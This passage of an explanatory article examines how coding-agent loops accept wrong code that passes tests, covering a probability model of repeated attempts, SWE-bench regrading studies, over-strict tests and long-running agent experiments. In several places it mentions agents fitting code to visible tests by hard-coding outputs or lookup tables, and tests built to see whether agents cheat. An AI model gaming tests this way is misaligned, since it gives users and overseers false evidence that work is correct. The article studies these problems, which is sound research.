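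With the generated tests, Nopol kept its three correct patches and gained a fourth, for a bug that the developers had fixed by changing a condition from "at least zero" to "greater than zero". Nopol's first patch had added a second condition, "less than zero", so the guarded code could never run. The generated tests led Nopol to change the second condition to "not equal to zero", which is equivalent to the developers' fix. The tests helped because the first patch had disabled behaviour that was already correct. Tests recorded from the buggy program can catch that kind of damage, but they can't expose a patch that fixes the bug only for the inputs in the visible tests.

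Newly written code has no earlier version to serve as an oracle. If a coding agent writes the tests itself, it bases the expected answers on its own reading of the task, so a misreading can put the same mistake into both the code and the tests.

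## The probability of a wrong answer when attempts are repeated

Whether a loop returns a correct solution or a false pass can depend on chance, as GenProg's patches for one student's median program showed. If each attempt starts afresh, elementary probability shows how the chance of a false pass changes as the loop makes more attempts.

### One task, many attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task can end in three ways. With probability *c*, the code is correct and passes the check. With probability *w*, the code is wrong but passes (a false pass). With probability *r* = 1 − *c* − *w*, the check rejects the code, and the loop tries again until an attempt passes or it has made *N* attempts.

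To return a correct solution on attempt *k*, the loop must first fail *k* − 1 times and then succeed, which has probability *r*^(*k*−1) × *c*. Adding this up over *N* attempts gives

P(the loop returns a correct solution) = *c* / (*c* + *w*) × (1 − *r*^*N*)

The second factor, 1 − *r*^*N*, is the chance that anything passes at all. Dividing by it gives the reliability of a pass:

P(the solution is correct, given that it passed) = *c* / (*c* + *w*)

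Repeating attempts makes the loop more likely to return a solution, but does not make that solution more likely to be correct. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a probability *c* = 0.01 of being correct and *w* = 0.04 of being wrong but passing the check. The loop finds a passing solution within ten attempts 40 per cent of the time and within a hundred attempts 99 per cent of the time, but in both cases only one in five of those solutions is correct.

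Collecting several passing solutions and picking one at random doesn't reduce the probability of a wrong answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that this is equivalent to taking the first solution that passes.

A check can also reject correct code, for example when a test demands something the specification never mentioned. Such faults are common. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in the checks of one benchmark for coding agents, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. The paper treats false passes as more serious because they limit what repeated attempts can achieve, while a wrongly rejected solution only loses credit. False rejections leave reliability unaffected if the check never accepts wrong code, since the loop can try again. If the check does accept some wrong code, false rejections make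 a passing solution less likely to be correct. A check that rejects half of all correct solutions halves *c* and leaves *w* unchanged, and on the hard task the share of passes that are correct falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

Repeating an ordinary test doesn't help, because it normally gives the same verdict every time. If a language model is the judge, a majority vote over several calls might help, but only if it lowers *w* relative to *c*. Iyengar tried this with a pool of eight judges. On mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Going from one call to nine made the judges accept 5 per cent more of the wrong answers and 3 per cent more of the right ones, and overall success hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

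### A mix of easy and hard tasks

A loop usually handles many tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose that half are easy, with *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.01, and half are hard, with *c* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.04 as before. A pass is correct 98 per cent of the time on an easy task and 20 per cent on a hard one, and nobody knows in advance which tasks are easy. The last column of the table assumes a score of 1 for a correct solution, −4 for a false pass and 0 for no answer.

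| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a pass | Passes that are correct | Mean payoff per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 91% | +0.155 |
| 2 | 43% | 89% | +0.196 |
| 3 | 51% | 87% | +0.184 |
| 5 | 60% | 83% | +0.099 |
| 10 | 70% | 76% | −0.151 |
| 50 | 96% | 61% | −0.934 |
| No limit | 100% | 59% | −1.049 |

The share of passing solutions that are correct falls from 91 to 59 per cent when attempts are repeated, although it stays constant for each task. With one attempt, nearly all passes come from easy tasks. The loop soon finishes those, so later passes come from the hard ones. A task that has failed nine times is almost certainly hard, so a solution that first passes on the tenth attempt is correct only 22 per cent of the time.

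Real tasks vary in difficulty. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, had the model gpt-5.4-mini try to fix 75 real Python bugs six times each. About 60 per cent of the attempts succeeded. They then repeated the 181 failed attempts from scratch with the same prompt, and only 30 per cent of those succeeded. If all the bugs had been equally hard, about 60 per cent of the repeated attempts would have succeeded too.

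In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the fall in reliability directly, on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic check, then asked human experts to judge a sample of the passing answers. The experts rejected 28 per cent of the sampled answers that took two attempts, 35 per cent of those that took three or four, and 49 per cent of those that took five to eight. Rao and colleagues are particularly concerned about lucky guesses, in which broken reasoning leads to the right answer. Mathematics differs from coding, but the pattern is the one the probability model predicts.

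### The best number of attempts

If a false pass does *L* times as much harm as a correct solution does good, an attempt is worth making when *c* is greater than *L* × *w*. If all tasks were alike, this would hold for every attempt or for none, so the loop should either run until something passes or never start.

For a mix of tasks, the best stopping point is in between. With *L* = 4, a first attempt gains 0.46 on average on an easy task and loses 0.15 on a hard one. The gain halves with each further round, because about half of the remaining easy tasks pass the check, while the loss shrinks by only 5 per cent per round. In the table, only the first two attempts are worth making.

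If a false pass carried no penalty, every extra attempt would increase the net benefit. Many benchmarks apply no such penalty, since they give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer. This scoring favours long loops even where a user would be better off with a loop that stops without an answer.

### How the argument held up on programming benchmarks

Repeated sampling was meant to let a weak, cheap model match a strong one by making enough attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of up to 10,000 attempts per problem, reported that unit tests accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) were the first to fully state and test the consequences of such errors, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

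The study used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python programming tasks. The original tests served as the completion check, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ served as held-out tests. There were 200 solutions per HumanEval task for most models, and at least 50 per MBPP task. The study estimated each model's accuracy with unlimited attempts, which is in effect *c* / (*c* + *w*) averaged over the tasks.

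The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more of its passing solutions were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several models would have been less accurate than GPT-4o was on its first attempt. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing solutions were wrong.

One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also converts each number to an integer. The function passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed extended tests that included fractions.

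To find the best limit on attempts, Stroebl and colleagues shuffled each model's 200 solutions a thousand times, took the first passing solution within each limit, and averaged the payoffs. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison. In many other cases it was below ten. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, so the model should not have tried at all. The Code Llama and Command models were exceptions. Their false passes became more common only slowly, and their best limit was much higher, especially when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain the difference.

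They also fitted a model with easy and hard tasks to the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58 per cent of the tasks were easy, with 87 per cent of attempts correct, and the rest were hard, with 13 per cent correct. The tests accepted a quarter of wrong solutions on both kinds of task. With these values, the share of passing solutions that are correct falls from 84 per cent with one attempt to 72 per cent with unlimited attempts. A check that is equally strict on every task can therefore be less reliable on the hard ones, because more of the code it tests there is wrong.

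The models in these results are old, and today's coding agents solve most of these short exercises on the first attempt, so the attempt counts are not a useful guide now. Stroebl and colleagues also studied only independent attempts, checked by human-written tests.

### What newer work adds

The formula is the same for every model, but *c* and *w* vary. Better models have a higher *c*, but a fixed set of tests can also catch a smaller share of their errors. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data for 17 models and found that the tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that strong models tend to make small mistakes that only unusual inputs reveal.

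This is consistent with the finding that weaker models produce more false passes, because the first percentage is a share of wrong attempts and the second is a share of passes. Suppose a weak model gets 10 per cent of its attempts right and the tests accept 1.5 per cent of the wrong ones. About 12 per cent of its passes are then wrong. If a strong model gets 90 per cent right and the tests accept 31 per cent of its mistakes, only about 3 per cent of its passes are wrong. The strong model is still more reliable, but on harder work it makes more mistakes, and the same kind of tests will miss many of them.

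Even current agents produce many false passes on realistic work. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the patch that each of 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a recent open model, had when a test first passed. In about half of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that contained the benchmark's hidden tests, but 28 per cent of the patches from these runs still failed the hidden tests. The agents chose which tests to run, so these loops did not have a fixed completion check. In one agent system, 25 to 34 per cent of the runs that passed such a test did so with a wrong patch, and only 2 to 6 per cent later reached a correct one. Stopping at a false pass would therefore have lost few correct solutions. This fits the two-type model, in which most false passes come from tasks that the agent would probably not have solved anyway.

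A false pass hides the fact that the task failed. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) replayed stored solutions to mathematics and programming problems and added false passes at a chosen rate. With an average of 16 attempts per task and a check that accepted 5 per cent of wrong answers, most of the tasks that the model could never solve ended with a wrong answer being accepted. The formula gives a similar result. With *c* = 0 and *w* = 0.05, the probability of a false pass within 16 attempts is 56 per cent. In one set of programming problems, the model could not solve 91 per cent of the tasks, so a loop with such a check would return mostly wrong code.

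Giving the most attempts to the hardest tasks makes this worse, because a pass on those tasks is the weakest evidence of a correct solution. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computing effort between tasks and found at least 13 that follow this rule without cutting off hopeless tasks. Bae argues against the rule for a reason that doesn't depend on false passes. With a limited budget, an extra attempt helps most on tasks of middling difficulty, because easy tasks are already solved and hopeless ones stay unsolved.

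Short trials can hide the harm that false passes do over many attempts. Iyengar shows that false passes reduce the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the average rate at which the check accepts wrong answers. If that rate is one in a thousand, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point, so the check looks nearly perfect. Over thousands of attempts, the same check can greatly reduce the success rate on hard tasks. Dorner et al. (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, prove a related result for checks that score each answer and accept those above a threshold: in general, one cannot predict accuracy over many attempts from accuracy over a few.

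### How many random tests are enough

The remedy is to make *w* small. If each test is drawn at random from the inputs the program will receive in use, the number of tests needed can be calculated. A program that is wrong on a share *e* of those inputs passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If it is wrong on 5 per cent of them, it passes ten tests 60 per cent of the time and 50 tests 7.7 per cent of the time.

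*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same reasoning in reverse. If *n* random tests produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, so 50 passing tests only rule out error rates above about 6 per cent. Certifying by random testing alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs would take about three billion tests.

Those figures are for a single program. A loop tries many, and each one is another chance for a bad program to slip through. Suppose the loop runs up to *K* candidates against the same *n* tests. The probability that at least one bad candidate passes cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule known as the *union bound*:

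P(some candidate with an error rate above *e* passes) ≤ *K* × (1 − *e*)^*n* ≤ *K* × exp(−*en*)

To keep this below an accepted risk *d*, the loop needs

*n* ≥ ln(*K*/*d*) / *e*

For 100 candidates, an error rate of 5 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, this comes to about 184 tests. A single candidate would need about 92, and 10,000 candidates about 276. The number of tests grows slowly with the number of attempts, so a long loop is not dangerous in itself, but reducing the error rate to a tenth takes ten times as many tests. By comparison, the student programs that Smith and colleagues used came with six to ten tests each.

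This formula is a standard result in learning theory, and *Compiling Deterministic Structure into SLM Harnesses* (2026) applies it to the plans an agent might follow. The formula still holds when the loop reuses the same tests on every candidate, because the agent receives only "fail" until the loop ends. Its fifth candidate is whatever it would write after four failures, whichever tests caused them. All *K* candidates therefore form a list that does not depend on the tests, and the bound covers the whole list. If the loop reports scores or individual failures, the next candidate depends on the tests, and the calculation needs the larger bounds used for held-out validation.

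The result also depends on the choice of *e*. A candidate that is wrong on 4 per cent of inputs can still pass, and so can one with a security hole that only an attacker's input would trigger.

### Why visible or hand-picked tests break the calculation

Developers pick the tests in most completion checks by hand, which can make a wrong solution more or less likely to pass than random tests would. The median function that returned its second argument passed three hand-picked tests. It is wrong two thirds of the time when three different numbers come in random order, so it would have had only a 4 per cent chance of passing three random tests. The HumanEval function that converted numbers to integers would have passed any number of tests that used only integers.

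A good tester can also choose tests that find faults better than random ones do. One test with an empty list may catch a fault that thousands of typical inputs would miss. The formula doesn't apply to tests chosen this way.

The bound also assumes that the candidates don't depend on the tests. But an agent that can read the tests, even randomly drawn ones, can write a program to fit them, such as a lookup table, however large *n* is.

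A bound is still possible, but it has to cover every program the agent might have written, not just the *K* it tried. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives one that depends on the program's length. With the same error rate and risk as before, this bound requires about 20,000 random tests for a program of 200 characters, instead of 184, and nearly a million for a program of 10,000 characters. Length matters because a lookup table has to contain its answers, and the answers to 20,000 tests do not fit into 200 characters. If a short program passes a very large number of varied tests, it almost certainly implements a general rule.

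Length is a crude measure, since a language model assigns much higher probability to some programs than to others. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) proves a version of the bound, based on 1987 work by Blumer and colleagues, that uses a program's prior probability, meaning its probability before anyone saw the tests. For a program with a prior probability of one in a thousand, the bound requires only about 230 tests. A program full of special cases copied from the tests would have a tiny prior probability, so it needs far more tests before passing them is strong evidence that it is correct. This supports a reviewer's instinct to distrust code with odd constants, though the bound is of little practical use when a check has only a dozen tests.

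### Agents that learn between attempts

The most serious objection to the basic model is that coding agents don't start afresh on each attempt. An agent that reads a failure report may do better next time, so *c* can rise between attempts. Bae explicitly excludes retries with feedback from a failed run from the model. The objection is correct, though limited. If an agent usually finds the real fault after a few rounds, a late pass may be more reliable than an early one, and the 22 per cent figure for the tenth attempt would be far too low.

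However, feedback can also raise *w*, because an agent can hard-code the expected output if the report includes it. The reliability of a pass depends on whether *c* or *w* rises by the larger factor.

In their bug-fixing experiment, Ye and colleagues gave each of the 181 failed attempts a plain retry and four retries with different records of the failure. The records were the transcript of the failed attempt, including its final test output; a lesson the model had written from that transcript; a short digest of the failing tests; and the lesson and digest together. The plain retries passed the tests for the bug 30 per cent of the time and the others 35 to 40 per cent, but none of these improvements was statistically significant.

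Ye and colleagues then ran the successful retries against each project's full test suite to check whether they failed other tests that the developers' own fix passed. Three of the 54 successful plain retries did, compared with 11 of the 71 successful retries with the transcript. Treating these failures as false passes, the transcript raised *c* from 28 to 33 per cent and *w* from about 2 to 6 per cent, so the share of passes that were correct fell from 94 to 85 per cent. With both the lesson and the digest, it fell to 78 per cent. With the lesson alone, which did not relay the test output directly, three of 67 successful retries failed other tests, and the share was about 96 per cent.

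These numbers are small, and the team decided on the wider check after seeing the main results. Many of the extra failures came from tests of one project's code formatting, and the difference shrank when the team left those out. The experiment also covers only one retry, while an agent in a long loop may read dozens of failure reports from the same fixed tests.

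## Regrading language-model patches with stronger tests and human reviewers

The best-known scores for coding agents come from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, and its later versions. Agents score by passing tests, so any wrong patches that pass also count towards the score. Several research teams have regraded patches that passed, either by running more tests or by having the software's maintainers review them.

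### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's developers later resolved by changing the code. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the change, and writes a patch. The grader then runs two groups of tests:

- Tests that failed before the developers' change and passed after it. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
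- Tests that passed both before and after the change. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A patch must pass both groups. The developers' own change, known as the reference fix, passes them by construction.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks. This review led to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks published in 2024 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Most of the regrading studies use this set.

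Agents normally don't see the grading tests or get feedback from them, though they can run the project's existing tests and write new ones. A wrong patch that passes has therefore not been fitted to the grading tests, and regrading it measures how well those tests catch errors more than it measures the effect of a loop. The results still matter for loops because a developer who used the same tests as a completion check would accept the same wrong patches.

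### A wrong patch that passed

One task was to make the `PolyFit` function in seaborn, a charting library, handle missing values. The function fits a curve to pairs of numbers, *x* and *y*, so the natural solution is to ignore any pair with a missing value. An agent built by IBM instead removed the missing values from *x* and *y* separately, and made the function stop with an error if the two lists then had different lengths.

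Suppose the data are (1,2), (2,4), (3,6) and (4,8), and some of the numbers are missing:

| Missing values | *x* after removal | *y* after removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers of the second pair | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 6, 8 | Correct |
| Only *x* of the second pair | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Stops with an error |
| *x* of the second pair and *y* of the third | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 8 | Fits a curve to (3,4), which is not in the data |

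The benchmark tested only the first situation, so the patch passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a test for the second, and the patch failed. The third is arguably worse for a user, who gets a wrong curve and no warning. The patch doesn't look like cheating. The agent anticipated lists of different lengths, but it responded with an error where the issue had asked for a working function.

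### Adding tests to find more false passes

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) regraded 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8 per cent) failed a test that the developers' fix passed. One patch made the web framework Django encode session data in a way that Django's own decoding function couldn't read.

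The team built a tool called PatchDiff to find faults that no existing test covered. It picks up to ten functions that the developers' tests call and that lead to the changed code. For each function, it shows a language model the agent's patch and the reference fix, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards tests whose results vary at random.

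PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6 per cent of the patches, but a difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. The team examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify the correct behaviour. In one such case, users could not save charts to a file because the chart's canvas could not be saved. The agent's patch saved the chart without its canvas, so a reloaded chart had none. The reference fix made the canvas available after reloading, which the issue did not require.

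Wang and colleagues used the 22 wrong patches and the failures in the full test run to estimate that 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong. If the undecided patches were all wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31 per cent. Better tests alone cannot narrow that range, because somebody first has to decide what the software should do.

Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. One of them resembles the deletions in the GenProg audit. SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The patch disabled the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

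For UTBoost, Yu, Zhu and their co-workers had GPT-4o write extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case in which an agent's patch and the reference fix gave different results. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. As with GenProg's patches, part of the problem was how the results were read. The grader reads test results from a log, and if an entry ran over two lines, it could mistake a comment for the name of a test and lose track of the real one. Fixing this exposed 79 wrongly passed patches. Two patches appear in both counts, so the total is 169.

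### Writing wrong patches on purpose

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched harder for weaknesses in the tests. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes new tests from the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests. It then loosens any test that depends on incidental details of the reference fix.
2. A technique called program slicing finds the lines that affect the changed code or that the changed code affects, within the same function or class. The model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
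3. The model writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference fix.
4. If a wrong patch still passes, the model writes a test to reject it. If a patch that is equivalent to the reference fix fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

The team applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78 per cent), and 251 tasks (50.2 per cent) had at least one patch that newly failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 per cent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

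The tests from the first step alone exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Covering the remaining lines raised this only to 198, but using the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. Covering every branch was not enough for the students' median programs either.

The regrading results vary widely:

| New tests | Passing patches regraded | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's own tests | 877 | 7.8% |
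| The same, with PatchDiff and inspection by hand | 877 | 11% (estimate) |
| UTBoost | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with over-strict tests | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, with those tests corrected | 11,041 | 19.8% |

Part of the variation comes from differences in the patches, since the first two rows cover older agents. But UTBoost and SWE-ABS regraded the same patches, and SWE-ABS rejected about 20 times as many. A low number of rejections may just mean that the new tests are weak too.

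A high number of rejected patches may mean that the tests are too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the SWE-ABS tests by hand and found 53 tasks whose tests required something specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests and describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6 per cent, but that is a share of tasks and does not show how many correct patches the tests had rejected. Excluding those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, so over-strict tests of this kind cannot explain most of the result.

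Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django issue asked for a database password to be passed to another program in a new way, which works only if the password is text. The new tests used passwords that were not text, such as numbers, and 25 patches failed because they did not convert them to text. The reference fix does convert them, but a developer could reasonably argue that a password should already be text. Most of the rejected patches seem to have had more serious faults. Of 100 that the team analysed, 47 had logic errors and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

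Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, recommend distinguishing between a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix and one that someone has judged wrong after comparing the difference with the requirements. They also want studies to keep an "uncertain" category. A difference alone doesn't make a patch wrong, because the reference fix is one developer's solution and may contain choices the requirements don't call for.

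### What maintainers would merge

A patch can work correctly and still not be good enough for a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis covers only patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

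METR asked the maintainers to review the patches like any other contribution, and did not tell them which ones an AI had written. It also gave them 47 of the reference fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. Reviewers differ in their judgements about code, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent would score 50 per cent after the correction. Even so, maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores with the correction and 35 points below without it. The correction assumes that maintainers reject good patches by AI systems as often as good patches by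 people. This may not hold, because maintainers may have recognised some of the reference fixes, which were already part of their projects.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not do its job, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, such as being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons describe wrong behaviour. A patch rejected for poor quality may still be a correct solution, so METR's "about half" is not a rate of false passes and is not directly comparable with the 20 per cent from SWE-ABS.

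The reasons also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not do what the task required. Claude Opus 4, the next model, passed the tests on many tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, and the only fault in those patches was poor code quality. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models.

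METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each agent submitted its patch once and could not revise it, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again. This caveat applies less to a loop that stops when the tests pass, because that loop also submits its patch before any maintainer has commented.

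The models in METR's study are now old. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades newer models by criteria that maintainers wrote, and gives no credit to a patch that fails an essential criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5 per cent. The score combines many criteria, so it isn't an acceptance rate, and the tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench. Cognition also sells a coding agent. Even so, the result suggests that models still struggled to meet maintainers' standards on large changes in late 2026.

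### Tests that reject correct solutions

Weak tests make agents look better than they are, but tests can also be too strict. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of these tasks, which make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

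The most common fault was a test that enforced a specific implementation. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show variable types in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent solves the problem but names its function something else, the tests crash before they check anything. Other tests covered behaviour missing from the description. In one SymPy task, the developers had fixed three issues at once, but the agent received the text of only one.

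OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with harder tasks. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The faults included tests that were too weak and tests that were too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired many of the tasks and removed others, leaving 642.

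A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test is weak, but showing that a test is over-strict is harder because a patch that fails it may simply be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On tasks that people had classified, the two models together flagged 89 per cent of the over-strict ones and 4 per cent of the sound ones. They then flagged 23 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

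One of the flagged tasks concerns a Django form that crashed if someone entered a very large year. The issue requires only that the crash stop, but the test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returned what the user had typed, as Django already did with other invalid dates, would fail.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. The loosened tests accepted 61 per cent of them. This would raise the scores of the top 30 entries by 7 to 12 percentage points and cancel much of the average 15-point drop that SWE-ABS found. A benchmark score may therefore be roughly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

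However, some of the newly accepted patches are probably wrong, because loosening a test can let mistakes through. When the model had to loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the patches that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a more convincing method. For each suspect test, an agent writes a patch that follows the task description but differs from the reference fix in the disputed detail. The test counts as faulty only if it rejects such a patch.

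METR's maintainers found much less of this problem. They reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and would have accepted a rejected patch on only one task. METR did not choose these patches at random, and a patch had to be good enough to merge, a higher standard than being correct. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, where over-strict tests are especially common.

Weak tests may still be the more common fault. In an audit of the official checks in several benchmarks for AI agents, *Veritas* (2026) reports 91 problems that made a check too lenient and 29 that made one too strict.

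### An over-strict check inside a loop

In a loop, an over-strict test sends the agent back to change code that was already right.

If the agent can read the test, it may satisfy the test harmlessly by renaming a function or returning "0-0-0". If it learns only that the check failed, it cannot tell an arbitrary demand from a real bug. It may then replace a correct solution with a worse one, or use up its budget on a task it had already finished. Tests that the agent writes itself can have the same problem. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest* that such tests can fail on the buggy program, pass with the reference fix and still reject another correct patch.

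An agent may also already know the arbitrary detail that a test requires. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. Passing an over-strict test can therefore be a sign that the model saw the answer in training.

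The worst tests pass only when the code is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 tasks, describes one from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Its developers had mistakenly made the rule "is not one of" work exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark copied tests that contained the mistake. In one test, the code must decide whether 3 is not one of the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is "true", but the code passes only if it returns "false".

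No correct program can pass this test, so any program that passes is wrong, even with a better agent or a larger budget. Researchers also write contradictory tests on purpose to see whether agents will cheat. When the contradiction is accidental, the most useful thing an agent can do is report that the test is wrong, but a loop that accepts only a passing check counts that report as another failure.

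## Experiments on long-running agents: more steps, larger projects, different searches

On SWE-bench, an agent changes a small part of an existing project and normally never sees the tests used to grade its work. An agent that builds a whole program may work for hours against tests it can run, and can produce more code than anyone will read. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to find out how much we can learn about such a program from a passing test suite.

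### Thirty programs built from scratch

Each of the 30 tasks comes with a written specification, starter code full of empty functions and a set of visible tests. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

The visible tests cover features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them, as the specification says users will. Every task has a reference program that passes both suites, so passing both is possible.

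Zhao's team ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with six other models. They made about 2,000 runs. One step of the loop is one session with the agent, limited to ten minutes (20 for compilers). An outer program decides which version of the code the next session starts from, and the team compared three ways of deciding:

- *Linear refinement* is Huntley's Ralph loop. Each step continues from the version before it, and the loop returns the last version, even if an earlier one passed more tests.
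- *Autoresearch*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, also works along a single line, but it keeps the version with the best visible score so far.
- *AIDE* searches a tree in which every node is a complete version of the program. At each step it picks the most promising node and adds a child by drafting something new, fixing a fault or improving what is there. The agent sees the history of its own branch but not of the others.

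Suppose three steps produce visible scores of 60, 80 and 70 per cent. Linear refinement continues from the version that scored 70, and Autoresearch returns to the one that scored 80. AIDE would probably also pick the version that scored 80, but it can try several continuations from there.

### Larger programs had larger gaps

In most settings, the visible scores were close to 100 per cent, whichever model wrote the code. The held-out scores varied widely. When a program passes nearly every visible test, its held-out gap is roughly the share of held-out tests it fails.

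The gap grew with the size of the program, which Zhao's team measured by the length of the reference version. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code (their abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. A gap of 100 means the program passed every visible test and no held-out test. Size is still a poor predictor for any single run, since it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21).

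Zhao's team attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a suite that tests features one at a time leaves more and more interactions untested. Some of the 27 points may also come simply from the larger programs having fewer visible tests per line. In the team's task list, the nine smallest tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while the eight largest average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. That is about ten visible tests per thousand lines for the small programs and one for the large ones. A project could avoid this drop by adding tests as it grows.

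Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model had a gap of zero. The team ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that is only a crude measure of programming ability. The comparison also mixes differences between models with differences between agents, since the GPT and Claude models ran in their makers' own tools and all the others ran in OpenCode.

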